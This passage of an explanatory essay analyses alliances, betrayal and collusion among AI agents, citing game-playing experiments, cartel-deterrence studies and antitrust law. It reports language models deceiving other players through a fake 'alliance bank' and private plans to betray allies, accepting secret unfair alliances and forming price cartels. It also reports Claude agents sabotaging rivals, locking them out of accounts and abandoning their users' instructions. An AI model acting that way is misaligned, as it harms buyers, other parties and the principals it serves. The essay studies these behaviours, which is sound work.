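| Adversary's budget against Player 1 | 0.88 | 1 | 0.09 to 1 |
| Player 1's payoff | 2.74 | 3.60 | 6.5 to 11.5 |
| Player 2's payoff | 9.61 | 10 | 5 to 10 |
| Both players' total | 12.35 | 13.60 | 16.5 |

Without a gift, the adversary spends most of its budget against the weak Player 1, then gains more by spending the rest against Player 2. A gift of 0.2 makes Player 1 harder to beat, so more of Player 1's contests are still worth fighting for. Even the last unit of the adversary's budget now earns slightly more against Player 1 (3.60) than it would against Player 2 (3.57). The adversary therefore leaves Player 2 alone, and Player 2 wins all its contests with a smaller budget than before.

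A gift of 0.69 raises the players' total the most, but it is risky for the giver, Player 2. It makes both fronts equally attractive to the adversary, which then loses nothing by sending most of its budget against Player 2, whose payoff could fall to 5. The best arrangement for the alliance may therefore need a further payment back to the giver.

Players can also hand over contests instead of money, as when one firm agrees to leave a market to another. Shah and Marden prove that giving money and giving contests can achieve the same maximum combined payoff. Either kind of gift alone benefits both players only in a limited range of games, but combining them can benefit both in almost every game.

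In this model, the allies never fight each other, so an ally can't use a gift against the giver. If only one player could win overall, Player 1 might later use the 0.2 against Player 2. The result therefore gives a player a reason to help an ally while a strong common rival remains, and that reason weakens as the rival does.

### A game designed for betrayal

In 1950, John Nash, Lloyd Shapley, Martin Shubik and Mel Hausner invented So Long Sucker, a board game in which players need one another's help but only one can win. De Carufel and Jerade (2024) set out the rules in *So Long Sucker*. Each of four players starts with chips of one colour, seven in Nash's version. On each turn, a player puts a chip on a pile and, within some limits, chooses who moves next. When a chip lands on another of the same colour, the player who owns that colour captures the pile, discards at least one of its chips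 and keeps the rest. Players may give chips away. A player who has no chips on their turn is out of the game unless someone gives them one.

The players may make deals publicly, but nothing enforces them. De Carufel and Jerade explain that a player can guarantee a capture only by making a deal. In their example, Red wants to capture a pile, but it is Yellow's turn. Yellow is short of chips, so Red offers to return a yellow chip from the pile if Yellow passes the turn to Red. Yellow has to act first, and after the capture only self-interest would make Red return the chip.

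When only two players are left, they have no third party to make deals with, and the chips they hold and the piles on the board can already determine who wins. An ally that would lose this endgame has to turn on its partner before their last common rival is eliminated.

In January 2026, one person ran an informal experiment in which language models played 162 games of So Long Sucker and made 15,736 decisions. The models were Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-OSS 120B, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 32B. The two most successful models swapped ranks when the length of the game changed.

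| | Three chips each, about 17 turns | Seven chips each, about 54 turns |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 67% of games won | 10% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9% | 90% |

Gemini often persuaded other players to deposit their chips in what it called an "alliance bank", promised to return them, and then closed the bank. The experimenter counted 107 cases in which a model's private notes contradicted its public messages. In one, a model publicly offered a player an alliance while privately planning to eliminate that player with another's help and then betray the helper.

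The experimenter concluded that longer games reveal a talent for deception that short ones hide. That may be true, but longer games also require more memory. A reader who tried the game found that Kimi lost track of who held which chips and announced eliminations that had not happened. Players who forget what they deposited in a bank are also easier to steal from. Gemini may have won the longer games partly because its opponents could no longer follow them.

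In 16 of the games, four copies of Gemini played one another. They never mentioned the bank and instead proposed taking turns, using the phrase "rotation protocol" 377 times. The experimenter interpreted this as cooperation with equals, citing the fact that each copy won about a quarter of the games. But four identical players would each win about a quarter of the time even if they constantly betrayed one another. The change in their messages is better evidence, though it comes from few games and might have occurred because identical models tend to settle on the same plan.

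### Private deals between people and models

In April 2026, O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues ran a larger and more careful experiment (*Cooperate to Compete*) using a simplified version of the board game Risk. Four players fight over 12 territories, most of which belong to four regions. Each player's secret objective is to control a particular pair of diagonally opposite regions, and the first to do so wins. There are only two such pairs, so any two players want either the same regions or entirely different ones. Even players who want different regions can't both win.

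Once per turn, a player may open a private conversation of up to eight messages with an opponent. A player may also send troops to strengthen an opponent's territory, as the giver does in a Lotto game. No rule enforces the deals players make. Players see only the territories they hold or border and the actions that involve them, so often only the victim can see a betrayal.

Forty people from the researchers' university played 82 games, each against three models. The researchers then replayed the same starting positions with only models, drawn from six by Google, OpenAI and xAI. They also tested the strongest, Gemini 3.1 Pro, separately.

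| | People | Average of the models | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games won | 41.5% | 22.0% | 44.6% |
| Negotiations that ended in a deal | 83.5% | 94.0% | 96.0% |
| Promises of troops per deal | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Agreements kept | 65.4% | 70.2% | 77.7% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro is the only model that O'Neill and colleagues' figures show to be a significantly more reliable partner than people. In their summary, they call people significantly less reliable than the models in general, but the gap of about five percentage points between people and the average model could easily be due to chance (p = 0.43). People clearly bargained harder, though, and were much less willing to promise troops.

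The researchers also changed how one model at a time played, over 162 starting positions. Ordinary agents won 22.2% of games. An agent that could not negotiate won 12.3%, which fits the idea that a player without allies is at a disadvantage when others can form alliances. This result does not show that negotiation benefits players in general, because exactly one player wins each game whether or not they talk. An agent told to deal with a single partner won 16.7%, but the difference from ordinary agents might be due to chance.

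An agent told to deceive when necessary won 32.7% of its games. It sent deceptive messages in 83% of its negotiations, up from 21%, yet kept 62% of its agreements, down from 71%. Much of its advantage may have come from misleading others about its plans rather than from breaking promises. Agents told to bargain harder or to ask for more troops also won more often, about 31% of the time. The opponents in all these games were other models with ordinary prompts, and the gains might shrink if everyone played the same way.

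### Votes, juries and models from the same company

*Agent Island* (Murphy, 2026) tested 49 models in 999 games modelled on the television show *Survivor*. Each game has seven players with anonymous names. In each of five rounds, every player chooses another for a private talk and makes a public case for staying, and then all vote secretly to eliminate someone. The five eliminated players then choose the winner from the last two. GPT-5.5 was by far the strongest model, winning 45% of its games (68 of 152), compared with the 14% expected of an average player.

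Murphy also examined whether the eliminated players favoured finalists from the company that made them. When the two finalists came from different companies, a model was 8.3 percentage points more likely than other models to vote for a finalist from its own company (95% confidence interval 4.7 to 11.8). The effect was largest for OpenAI finalists, at 15.7 points. It was 10.4 points for Google, 7.5 for xAI and 3.7 for Anthropic, but none of these three differed clearly from zero.

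Models from one company may favour each other because they argue in similar ways and find each other's arguments convincing, rather than out of loyalty. The players didn't know which models they faced, and an eliminated player had nothing to gain from the result. The effect on who wins is modest. If the other four voters are equally likely to choose either finalist, one voter with an average bias raises its favourite's chance from 50% to about 53%. But this preference could still matter in markets where a few companies supply most of the agents, since it would give some agents allies without any agreement or messages.

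In a sample game, an alliance followed almost exactly the course that the size principle suggests. With five players left, three had promised not to vote against one another, just enough for a majority. A fourth player publicly pointed out that two of the three were using nearly identical phrases, and the three promptly voted that player out. That player's ally was eliminated next. Only the three partners remained, and two of them eliminated the third. One of these two finalists told the jury that it had cast this vote "despite strong ties", as proof that it put its principles before its friends, but the jury chose the other.

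### Offers of a secret alliance

Players in these games form their own alliances, but Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, offered agents a way to work secretly with one partner against the others. The agents played two four-player games, a bluffing card game and a contest over a shared resource that players also have to maintain. An alliance began only if the chosen partner agreed, and either agent could refuse without penalty.

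Most of the twelve models accepted the offer of an alliance, even though it described the advantage as unfair to the other players. Their answers depended heavily on the offer's wording, and models that refused one description of the alliance often accepted another. A refusal is therefore weak evidence that a model would reject such an alliance in general. Accepting did not always lead to an alliance, because some models mostly approached a partner that turned them down.

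Once an alliance was active, its members protected each other and earned more, and the gap between them and the other players grew. However, Zeng and Rudzicz tested actual play only with four small open models, so it is unclear whether stronger models would use a secret alliance as effectively or betray it more often. The allies also had less reason to betray each other than they would in a contest for a single prize, because they collected points over many games and could both finish well ahead.

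### When allies turn, and on whom

None of these experiments systematically measured when agents betray their allies. O'Neill and colleagues report how many agreements players kept over a whole game, but not whether they broke more of them near the end. The individual games that they and Murphy describe suggest that betrayal often comes late. In one game of *Cooperate to Compete*, Yellow formed alliances with both Blue and Green and persuaded Blue to attack Green. Blue later betrayed Yellow. Yellow pretended to forgive Blue, accepted its help again and betrayed it on the final turn to win. Such examples fit the case in which each ally hopes the other will stay loyal a little longer, but not the full backward argument, by which the first betrayal should come at once. However, researchers choose examples that make good stories, which favors late betrayals.

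The evidence on targets is a little stronger. O'Neill and colleagues measured how separate players kept the opponents they negotiated with from those they attacked. The average model scored 0.93, people 0.85 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.84, with higher scores meaning more separation. People and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most successful players, were thus more willing to attack opponents they had negotiated with, although this doesn't prove that it made them win. In elimination games, a strong ally is useful only while other opponents remain. A player may therefore prefer to drop that ally, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did, because a weaker one will be easier to beat at the end.

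A bad reputation does an agent little harm in *Cooperate to Compete*, where deals are private and the game ends as soon as somebody wins. This may be why deception worked so well. Agents that dealt with one partner at a time kept more of their agreements (77% rather than 71%). Repeated dealings may have made them more careful, or they may just have had fewer conflicting promises to keep.

In *Agent Island*, betrayed players sit on the jury that chooses the winner, so a player has a reason to treat its allies well, or at least to be polite when it betrays them. Players in the sample game constantly cited their record of keeping promises. That game doesn't show whether juries punish betrayal, because both finalists had voted against the same ally. Murphy has published the logs of all 999 games, so other researchers could check how betrayed players voted. But even a clear answer would be weak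 evidence about agents that keep one identity and have money at stake, because the models gain nothing real by winning and their names change from game to game.

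## What can hold a coalition together, and what can break it up

Players in *Agent Island* and *Cooperate to Compete* could promise one another anything, but only self-interest held them to it. A platform's designer can change how much an agent earns by breaking a promise. Someone who wants agents to share a resource will try to make defection less profitable, while a regulator who wants sellers to compete will try to make it more profitable.

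### Four ways to make defection less profitable

A contract ties payments to what each agent does. In the market with two sellers, where each produces 3 or 4 units, a contract could require a seller that produces 4 to pay the other seller 3. If both produce 4, the payments cancel out. The table shows what one seller earns.

| | Rival produces 3 | Rival produces 4 |
|---|---|---|
| No contract, seller produces 3 | 18 | 15 |
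| No contract, seller produces 4 | 20 | 16 |
| Contract, seller produces 3 | 18 | 18 |
| Contract, seller produces 4 | 17 | 16 |

With the contract, a seller earns more by producing 3, whatever its rival does. Any payment above 2 is enough, as with the platform's fine in the earlier example. The fine left a loyal seller with only 15 if its rival cheated, but here the loyal seller receives the payment, so it earns 18 whether or not its rival cheats. The sellers do need someone who can observe both outputs and transfer the payment.

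A mediator acts for any agent that delegates its decision, following a rule that everyone knows in advance. Suppose the mediator produces 3 for each seller if both delegate, but 4 for a seller that delegates alone. If both delegate, each earns 18. If only one delegates, the other faces a rival producing 4 and earns at most 16. A seller that delegates alone does no worse than if it had chosen to produce 4 itself. The mediator needs no side payments, and it responds to a defection in the same round, before the defector can profit.

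When agents deal with each other repeatedly, they can punish a defector in later rounds. A seller that cheats gains 2 in one round and loses 2 in every round of competition that follows, so a patient seller complies. With reputation, agents that have not yet met the cheater can punish it too, by looking up its record and refusing to cooperate. This requires agents to keep the same names and to have records that others can interpret. A record showing that a seller produced 4 last month doesn't show whether it broke a promise or was retaliating against another seller that had.

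### The same devices support cartels

Suppose two agents share a server, and each sends 3 or 4 requests at a time. The server slows down as it fills, so each request is worth 12 minus the total number sent. The agents therefore have the same payoffs as the two sellers, and the same contract would keep the server fast for both without hurting anyone else. When the two sellers sign it, they gain 4 together, but their buyers lose 14. A program that checked quantities and moved the payments would work the same way in both cases.

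*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this point. Contracts and mediation can each sustain, among selfish players, any outcome that every player prefers to a Nash equilibrium of the original game. Repetition and a detailed form of reputation can each do the same if further rounds are likely enough. The buyers in the seller market make no choices in the game, so they don't count as players, and a cartel among the sellers qualifies. The theorem doesn't guarantee cooperation, because universal defection also remains an equilibrium.

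### How language models used them

*CoopEval* tests these devices in four social dilemmas, games in which all players do better by cooperating but self-interest leads them to defect:

- In the prisoner's dilemma, two players earn 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. A lone defector earns 3 and its victim nothing.
- In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a price from $2 to $5. Both receive the lower price, but the player who named it gets $2 more and the other $2 less, so each wants to undercut the other slightly.
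- In the trust game, one player can invest and the other can share the return. Both earn 10 if they cooperate, but a second player that keeps everything earns 20 and leaves the investor with nothing.
- In the public goods game, three players can each contribute 1 to a pot. The game multiplies the pot by 1.5 and divides it equally, so each contributor gets back only half of what it put in.

The six models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3 30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. Each was instructed to maximise its own points. For contracts and mediation, the players first proposed their own contracts or mediators, voted on them and then played under the winner. In repeated games, each round had an 80% chance of leading to another. In one version of reputation, players saw their partner's recent games. In the other, they also saw those of the partner's past partners,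 their partners, and so on.

In the table, 0 is the result if everyone defects and 1 the result if everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which models that earned more became more common.

| | Average score | Score after selection |
|---|---|---|
| No device | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Reputation, with partners' histories | 0.227 | – |
| Reputation, own history only | 0.321 | – |
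| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.801 | 0.999 |

All the devices helped, but their ranking is less certain. The paper gives margins of ±0.14 for repetition and ±0.08 for mediation, so the difference between these two devices may be due to chance. Contracts scored higher than mediation partly because GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate to the winning mediator. GPT-4o scored only 0.24 under mediation, while Claude and both versions of Gemini scored above 0.85. Once selection had reduced the number of weak players, contracts, mediation and repetition were practically equal.

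Reputation did badly because the models cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no record, so good conduct earned no reward. In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde suggests this happened because contracts spell out the new incentives, whereas agents have to work out for themselves what a partner's history implies. Tewolde adds that a shared rule for judging past conduct might make reputation more effective.

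Cooperation also didn't give the models equal shares. Under contracts, Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.14 points, more than a player gets from full cooperation, while Claude averaged 0.56. Gemini's extra points must have come from other players, either through transfers under the contracts or by defecting against a partner that cooperated.

*CoopEval* had no buyers or other outsiders, so it doesn't directly show that models would use contracts to fix prices. But the sellers in the pricing experiments had much the same instruction, to maximise their own profit, and many tried to collude without a contract. Tewolde and colleagues warn that their results could help agents collude. Courts won't normally enforce a cartel's contract, so its members would need a platform or program that carries out agreements without checking their purpose.

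### A contest whose losers gave way

Agents sometimes keep an agreement that nobody enforces, but they can also sabotage one another. Anthropic gave three copies of the same Claude model tasks that only one of them could complete. Each had to rewrite the same Python program in a different programming language, and none knew at first about the others. The agents soon assumed that their rivals were obstructing them on purpose. They locked one another out of accounts and wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down the others' work.

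Anthropic ran 120 episodes of up to four hours with each model. Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled, but 98% of those with Claude Mythos 5 ended in a truce. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents agreed to a tournament that compared how well the program performed in each language. In the example Anthropic describes, the Rust version won, and the Go and TypeScript agents abandoned their users' instructions and let the Rust agent take over.

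All three agents have a reason to agree to a contest, but the losers may have no reason to accept the result. Suppose each agent values completing its task at 1, and continuing to fight would give each a one-in-three chance of success but reduce its payoff by c. A contest gives the same chance without that reduction, so all three gain by agreeing to it. But a loser that concedes gets nothing, while one that goes back to fighting can expect 1/3 − c. A loser that cares only about its task will therefore concede only if c is at least 1/3.

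Anthropic did not test why the losers conceded, but the criterion probably helped. The agents had agreed on it beforehand and could all measure it, so a loser couldn't plausibly claim to have won, and a new attack would have been an obvious breach. The criterion didn't have to be neutral, as the Rust agent expected its language to win and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping".

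The model's dispositions probably also mattered, since Mythos 5 agents nearly always reached a truce, with or without a tournament. A loser that cares more about ending the conflict than about finishing its task has no reason to start fighting again. Agents whose owners would lose money by conceding might behave differently.

### A ban in the prompt against real penalties

The simplest way to discourage a cartel is to tell agents not to form one. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) compared this instruction with penalties in the two-firm, two-product market where Lin and colleagues had seen firms specialise. The firms ran on GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast or Gemini 2.5 Flash, with some pairs using the same model and others using two different ones.

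In the first condition, the firms simply pursued profit. In the second, their prompts also banned collusion and market division. In the third, one program checked the firms' outputs and market shares for signs of collusion, and another applied a published scale of sanctions. The sanctions rose from a warning to fines of 35%, 75% and 100% of a round's profit, and then to suspension from the market. Firms could return to good standing by competing again.

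The researchers scored collusion from 0 to 4 by comparing specialisation and market concentration with their levels in the Nash equilibrium. Each condition had 90 runs.

| | Average score | Runs with severe collusion |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 3.10 | 50.0% |
| Ban in the prompt | 3.02 | 44.4% |
| Penalties | 1.82 | 5.6% |

Penalties reduced the score for all six pairings of models. The ban had no consistent effect, lowering the average score for two Grok firms from 3.20 to 2.40 but raising it for two GPT-5 Mini firms from 2.93 to 3.60.

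Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues give a simple condition for deterrence. If p is the chance that collusion leads to a penalty, S is the cost of the penalty and Δπ is the extra profit from colluding for a round, then

p × S ≥ Δπ

is enough to make collusion unprofitable. In the three-seller market, a full cartel adds 3 to each seller's profit per round. If collusion leads to a penalty in one round out of four, the penalty has to cost at least 12, which is everything a member earns in that round.

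The threat of penalties was rarely enough on its own. The program had to act in 81 of the 90 runs, and it imposed 427 fines in total. The firms seem to have learned more from paying fines than from reading about them.

It's also unclear how much buyers gained. The program penalised the same two things that the score measures, so firms could improve their score by specialising less without necessarily lowering prices. Their total profit fell by 16%, but fines accounted for some of that drop. The researchers acknowledge that they tested only two firms, which could not message each other, and that firms might learn to exploit fixed limits.

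The ban failed in a test of one written policy on three fairly small models, so the result doesn't show that agents can't be made to refuse collusion. Claude Opus 5.5 repeatedly rejected collusion in the vending-machine games. Training may prevent it even when a paragraph in the prompt doesn't.

### Paying a member to defect

Competition authorities also try to turn cartel members against each other. Under a leniency programme, the first member to confess and provide evidence escapes punishment, while the others face fines. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) calls this a "race to confess". MAN revealed the European truck cartel and avoided a fine of about 1.2 billion euros. The European Commission fined the other manufacturers 2.93 billion euros in total, with reductions for some that cooperated later.

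Suppose a member expects the cartel to earn it another 30, and faces a fine of 30 if the authority finds out, which it considers 20% likely. If it trusts its partners not to confess, silence is worth 30 − 6 = 24. If a partner confesses, it loses 30 instead. With a chance r that a partner confesses, silence is worth

24(1 − r) − 30r = 24 − 54r.

Under a leniency programme, confessing first is worth 0, so the member should confess if r is above 4/9, or about 44%. Without leniency, it would have no reason to confess, because confessing would mean paying 30. Immunity works by making members distrust one another, so a cartel whose members trust one another enough can survive it. A cash reward of more than 24 would make confessing worthwhile even for a member that trusted its partners completely.

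The United States now offers such rewards, according to *Old Crime, New Code*, a May 2026 speech by Daniel Glad, who leads criminal antitrust enforcement at the US Justice Department. In January 2026, the department paid its first reward, $1 million, to a person whose information led to charges of bid rigging in online car auctions. A company that wants to be the first to report a cartel now has to act before its own employees do, as well as before the other members. Glad expects this to matter especially for pricing software, because engineers, data scientists and salespeople may all know how it works.

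A leniency programme can also help a cartel, because a member that catches another cheating can threaten to confess, which may frighten the cheater more than a price war would. The programme is therefore most useful against cartels whose members already doubt one another.

Idowu and colleagues propose a leniency scheme for AI agents, in which a platform gives immunity to the first agent that stops colluding and hands over its logs. Later confessions would earn less. They want betrayal to be the better choice whatever the other agents do. In the example above, that would require a reward as well as immunity. Sanctions also have to affect someone who cares about them. An owner can replace a banned agent with a slightly altered copy, so a platform that punishes only the agent may achieve little.

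Authorities can also remove what a cartel needs to function. Idowu and colleagues describe how the European Commission made container shipping companies stop publishing non-binding plans for future prices, which rivals could use as signals. A sealed-bid auction lets a member undercut the agreed price without the others noticing in time to respond. New entrants can also weaken a cartel. When Free Mobile entered the French market in 2012, the three established operators stopped holding back cheap phone plans and launched low-cost brands.

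### What counts as an agreement

The Sherman Act requires proof of an agreement before it punishes price-fixing. In *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.* (2026), the US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit describes such an agreement as a "meeting of minds" or a "conscious commitment to a common scheme". Proving one requires evidence beyond matching prices, such as a motive to conspire or conduct against a firm's own interest, because competitors may arrive at the same prices independently.

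By this test, emails in which agents set a price floor are strong evidence of an agreement, while price matching through a public listings board, as in Anthropic's pricing game, is much weaker evidence. American law therefore covers the cartels in the vending-machine games far better than the high prices that Fish and colleagues' agents reached without messaging each other.

Sellers can also coordinate through a shared supplier. Lawyers compare such an arrangement to a wheel, with the supplier as the hub, its dealings with each competitor as the spokes and an agreement among the competitors as the rim. Courts usually weigh the arrangement's harms against its benefits unless the competitors have agreed among themselves, in which case it counts as price-fixing and is illegal whatever its benefits.

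In the Third Circuit's case, guests accused Atlantic City casino hotels of fixing room rates through software from a company called Cendyn. According to the complaint, each hotel supplied private data on its prices and occupancy, and the hotels followed the software's recommendations 90% of the time. A lower court dismissed the case because it saw no rim, meaning no agreement among the hotels themselves, but the Third Circuit reversed the dismissal in July 2026. Less than a year earlier, the Ninth Circuit, another appeals court, had upheld the dismissal of a similar case about Las Vegas hotels, according to Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026).

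Holland & Knight (2026) suggests that a claim in these cases may be more likely to survive if competitors supplied private data that the software pooled to recommend prices. Such software resembles a mediator, since it recommends prices to several sellers and can take all of them into account. But the Third Circuit decided only that the guests' case could continue, and the guests still have to prove it.

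### Who is liable

An AI agent can't pay a fine or go to prison, so liability has to fall on people and companies. Glad argues that the intent lies with the people who choose to feed such a system and act on its results. An executive who knowingly uses an agent to fix prices is as responsible as one who fixes them in person. Prosecutors need to show that the conduct was intentional, but not that the defendant knew it was a crime. According to Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026), individuals face up to ten years in prison and companies face fines of up to $100 million.

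The harder case is an owner who tells an agent only to maximise profit and never learns that it has formed a cartel. Many experiments in which agents colluded began with that instruction. Glad raises the question of autonomous agents that coordinate with each other but says the speech does not preview a theory for charging anyone. An owner who has read the agent's messages and leaves it running is in a much weaker position than one who had no reason for suspicion.

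### The RealPage settlements

The largest American dispute over pricing software concerns RealPage, whose programs recommend rents to landlords. The Justice Department alleged that the software used competing landlords' private data and included features that limited rent cuts. Under a settlement the department proposed in November 2025, RealPage must stop using competitors' private data to determine rents. Any private data it uses to train its models must be at least 12 months old, and a court-appointed monitor will check its compliance. The department later referred to the settlement as a final judgment entered by a court.

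A year's delay in detecting cheating would not by itself break up a patient cartel. If the three sellers chose their output monthly and learned of a breach only after 12 months, cheating would still be unprofitable if the discount factor δ were at least 0.95 per month, and ordinary interest rates imply a δ well above that. The ban on using rivals' private data to set rents matters more, because it removes information the software could use to coordinate rents.

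Renters separately sued RealPage and about 50 large landlords. A federal court has approved settlements worth nearly $360 million, according to a filing of 15 October that Strupp (2026) reports in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*. The defendants deny wrongdoing, and the court has not decided who was right (Angeion Group's official settlement website, *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*).

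Morrison Foerster reports that a federal court has also let a group of states proceed against RealPage and three landlords. The landlord LivCor agreed to pay nine states $7 million (Law360, *Blackstone's LivCor Cuts $7M Rent-Fixing Deal With 9 States*), and two other landlords settled with the District of Columbia for $9.3 million (Law360, *DC Inks $9.3M Deals With 2 More Landlords In RealPage Case*). These settlements have changed how RealPage does business, but they set no precedent on whether its software broke the law, and they offer even less guidance on agents that negotiate for themselves.

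### European law

European Union law also forbids concerted practices, in which firms knowingly cooperate instead of competing, even if they never reach an agreement. In the *Eturas* case of 2016, the operator of a booking system sent travel agencies a message about a limit on discounts. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that national courts could presume that agencies aware of the message had taken part in a concerted practice, unless they had distanced themselves from it, for example by objecting.

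If an agent reads a rival's proposed price floor and stays silent, its owner might therefore risk liability in Europe, though a court would first have to decide whether the agent's knowledge counts as the owner's. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors are similar to Glad in that a firm can't escape liability by blaming its pricing algorithm.

European authorities continue to punish conventional cartels. Idowu and colleagues report that in 2025 the European Commission fined Delivery Hero and Glovo 329 million euros for dividing up markets, exchanging sensitive information and agreeing not to recruit each other's staff. Morrison Foerster's highlights of European developments in the third quarter of 2026 include action on bid rigging and a fine for giving misleading information in a merger review, but nothing on AI agents.

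### Buyouts and merger review

Merger law doesn't require proof of a conspiracy. American law forbids acquisitions that may substantially lessen competition, and EU law forbids those that would significantly impede it. Under their 2023 guidelines, American authorities presume that a merger is illegal if it raises the concentration index by more than 100 points, to above 1,800. They add together the merging firms' existing shares, so a merger between two of the three equal sellers would raise the index from 3,333 to about 5,556.

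Authorities could therefore challenge the merger over the price rise from 3 to 4, even though merging would lose the two sellers money in the Cournot market. Buying both rivals would be even harder to defend, whether or not the buyer made each offer conditional on the other. Reviewers also consider whether a merger would make it easier for the remaining sellers to coordinate.

Small purchases may escape notice, since companies have to report deals in advance only above certain sizes. In the United States, the basic threshold is over $100 million. Authorities can challenge smaller deals if they learn about them, but an agent could buy out many small rivals quickly.

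Paying a competitor just to stay away is legally riskier than buying its business. In *Palmer v. BRG of Georgia* (1990), one company that sold bar exam courses had left the Georgia market to another in return for a share of the revenue. The US Supreme Court treated this as an illegal division of markets. An agent that pays a rival to stop trading, without acquiring anything from it, could expose its owner to the same charge.

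### Whether the law needs new rules

Glad argues that existing law is enough. The ban on price-fixing has never depended on how competitors communicate, and software leaves more evidence than a conversation in a hotel, because every automated bid and every query to a language model can be recorded. The Third Circuit's ruling supports this view, because the court applied a statute from 1890 to a pricing program.

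The case for new rules is strongest when investigators have no agreement to find. The agents in Keppo and colleagues' study raised prices without exchanging messages, and an owner may not know what its agent has arranged. Intent is difficult to prove in such cases, but buyers pay the same high prices. Investigations also take years, while the agents in Anthropic's pricing game had a price floor by the third round.

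A law against high prices would be hard to apply because a court would have to decide what the competitive price was. Legislators can instead regulate the tools used to set prices. Since January 2026, California has banned using or distributing a shared pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy. The law also forbids pressuring others to adopt the algorithm's prices, and it makes such cases easier to bring. But the ban on using an algorithm depends on a conspiracy, so it doesn't cover agents that learn separately to keep prices high.

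Platforms could act faster than courts by limiting what sellers can see of one another's prices, or by imposing automatic penalties like those in Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' experiment. But a monitor that treats every sign of coordination as collusion would also punish agents for sharing a server sensibly. A more modest rule would require owners to keep their agents' messages and transaction records. Glad's argument depends on such records, and at present the agent's builder often decides what the software stores.
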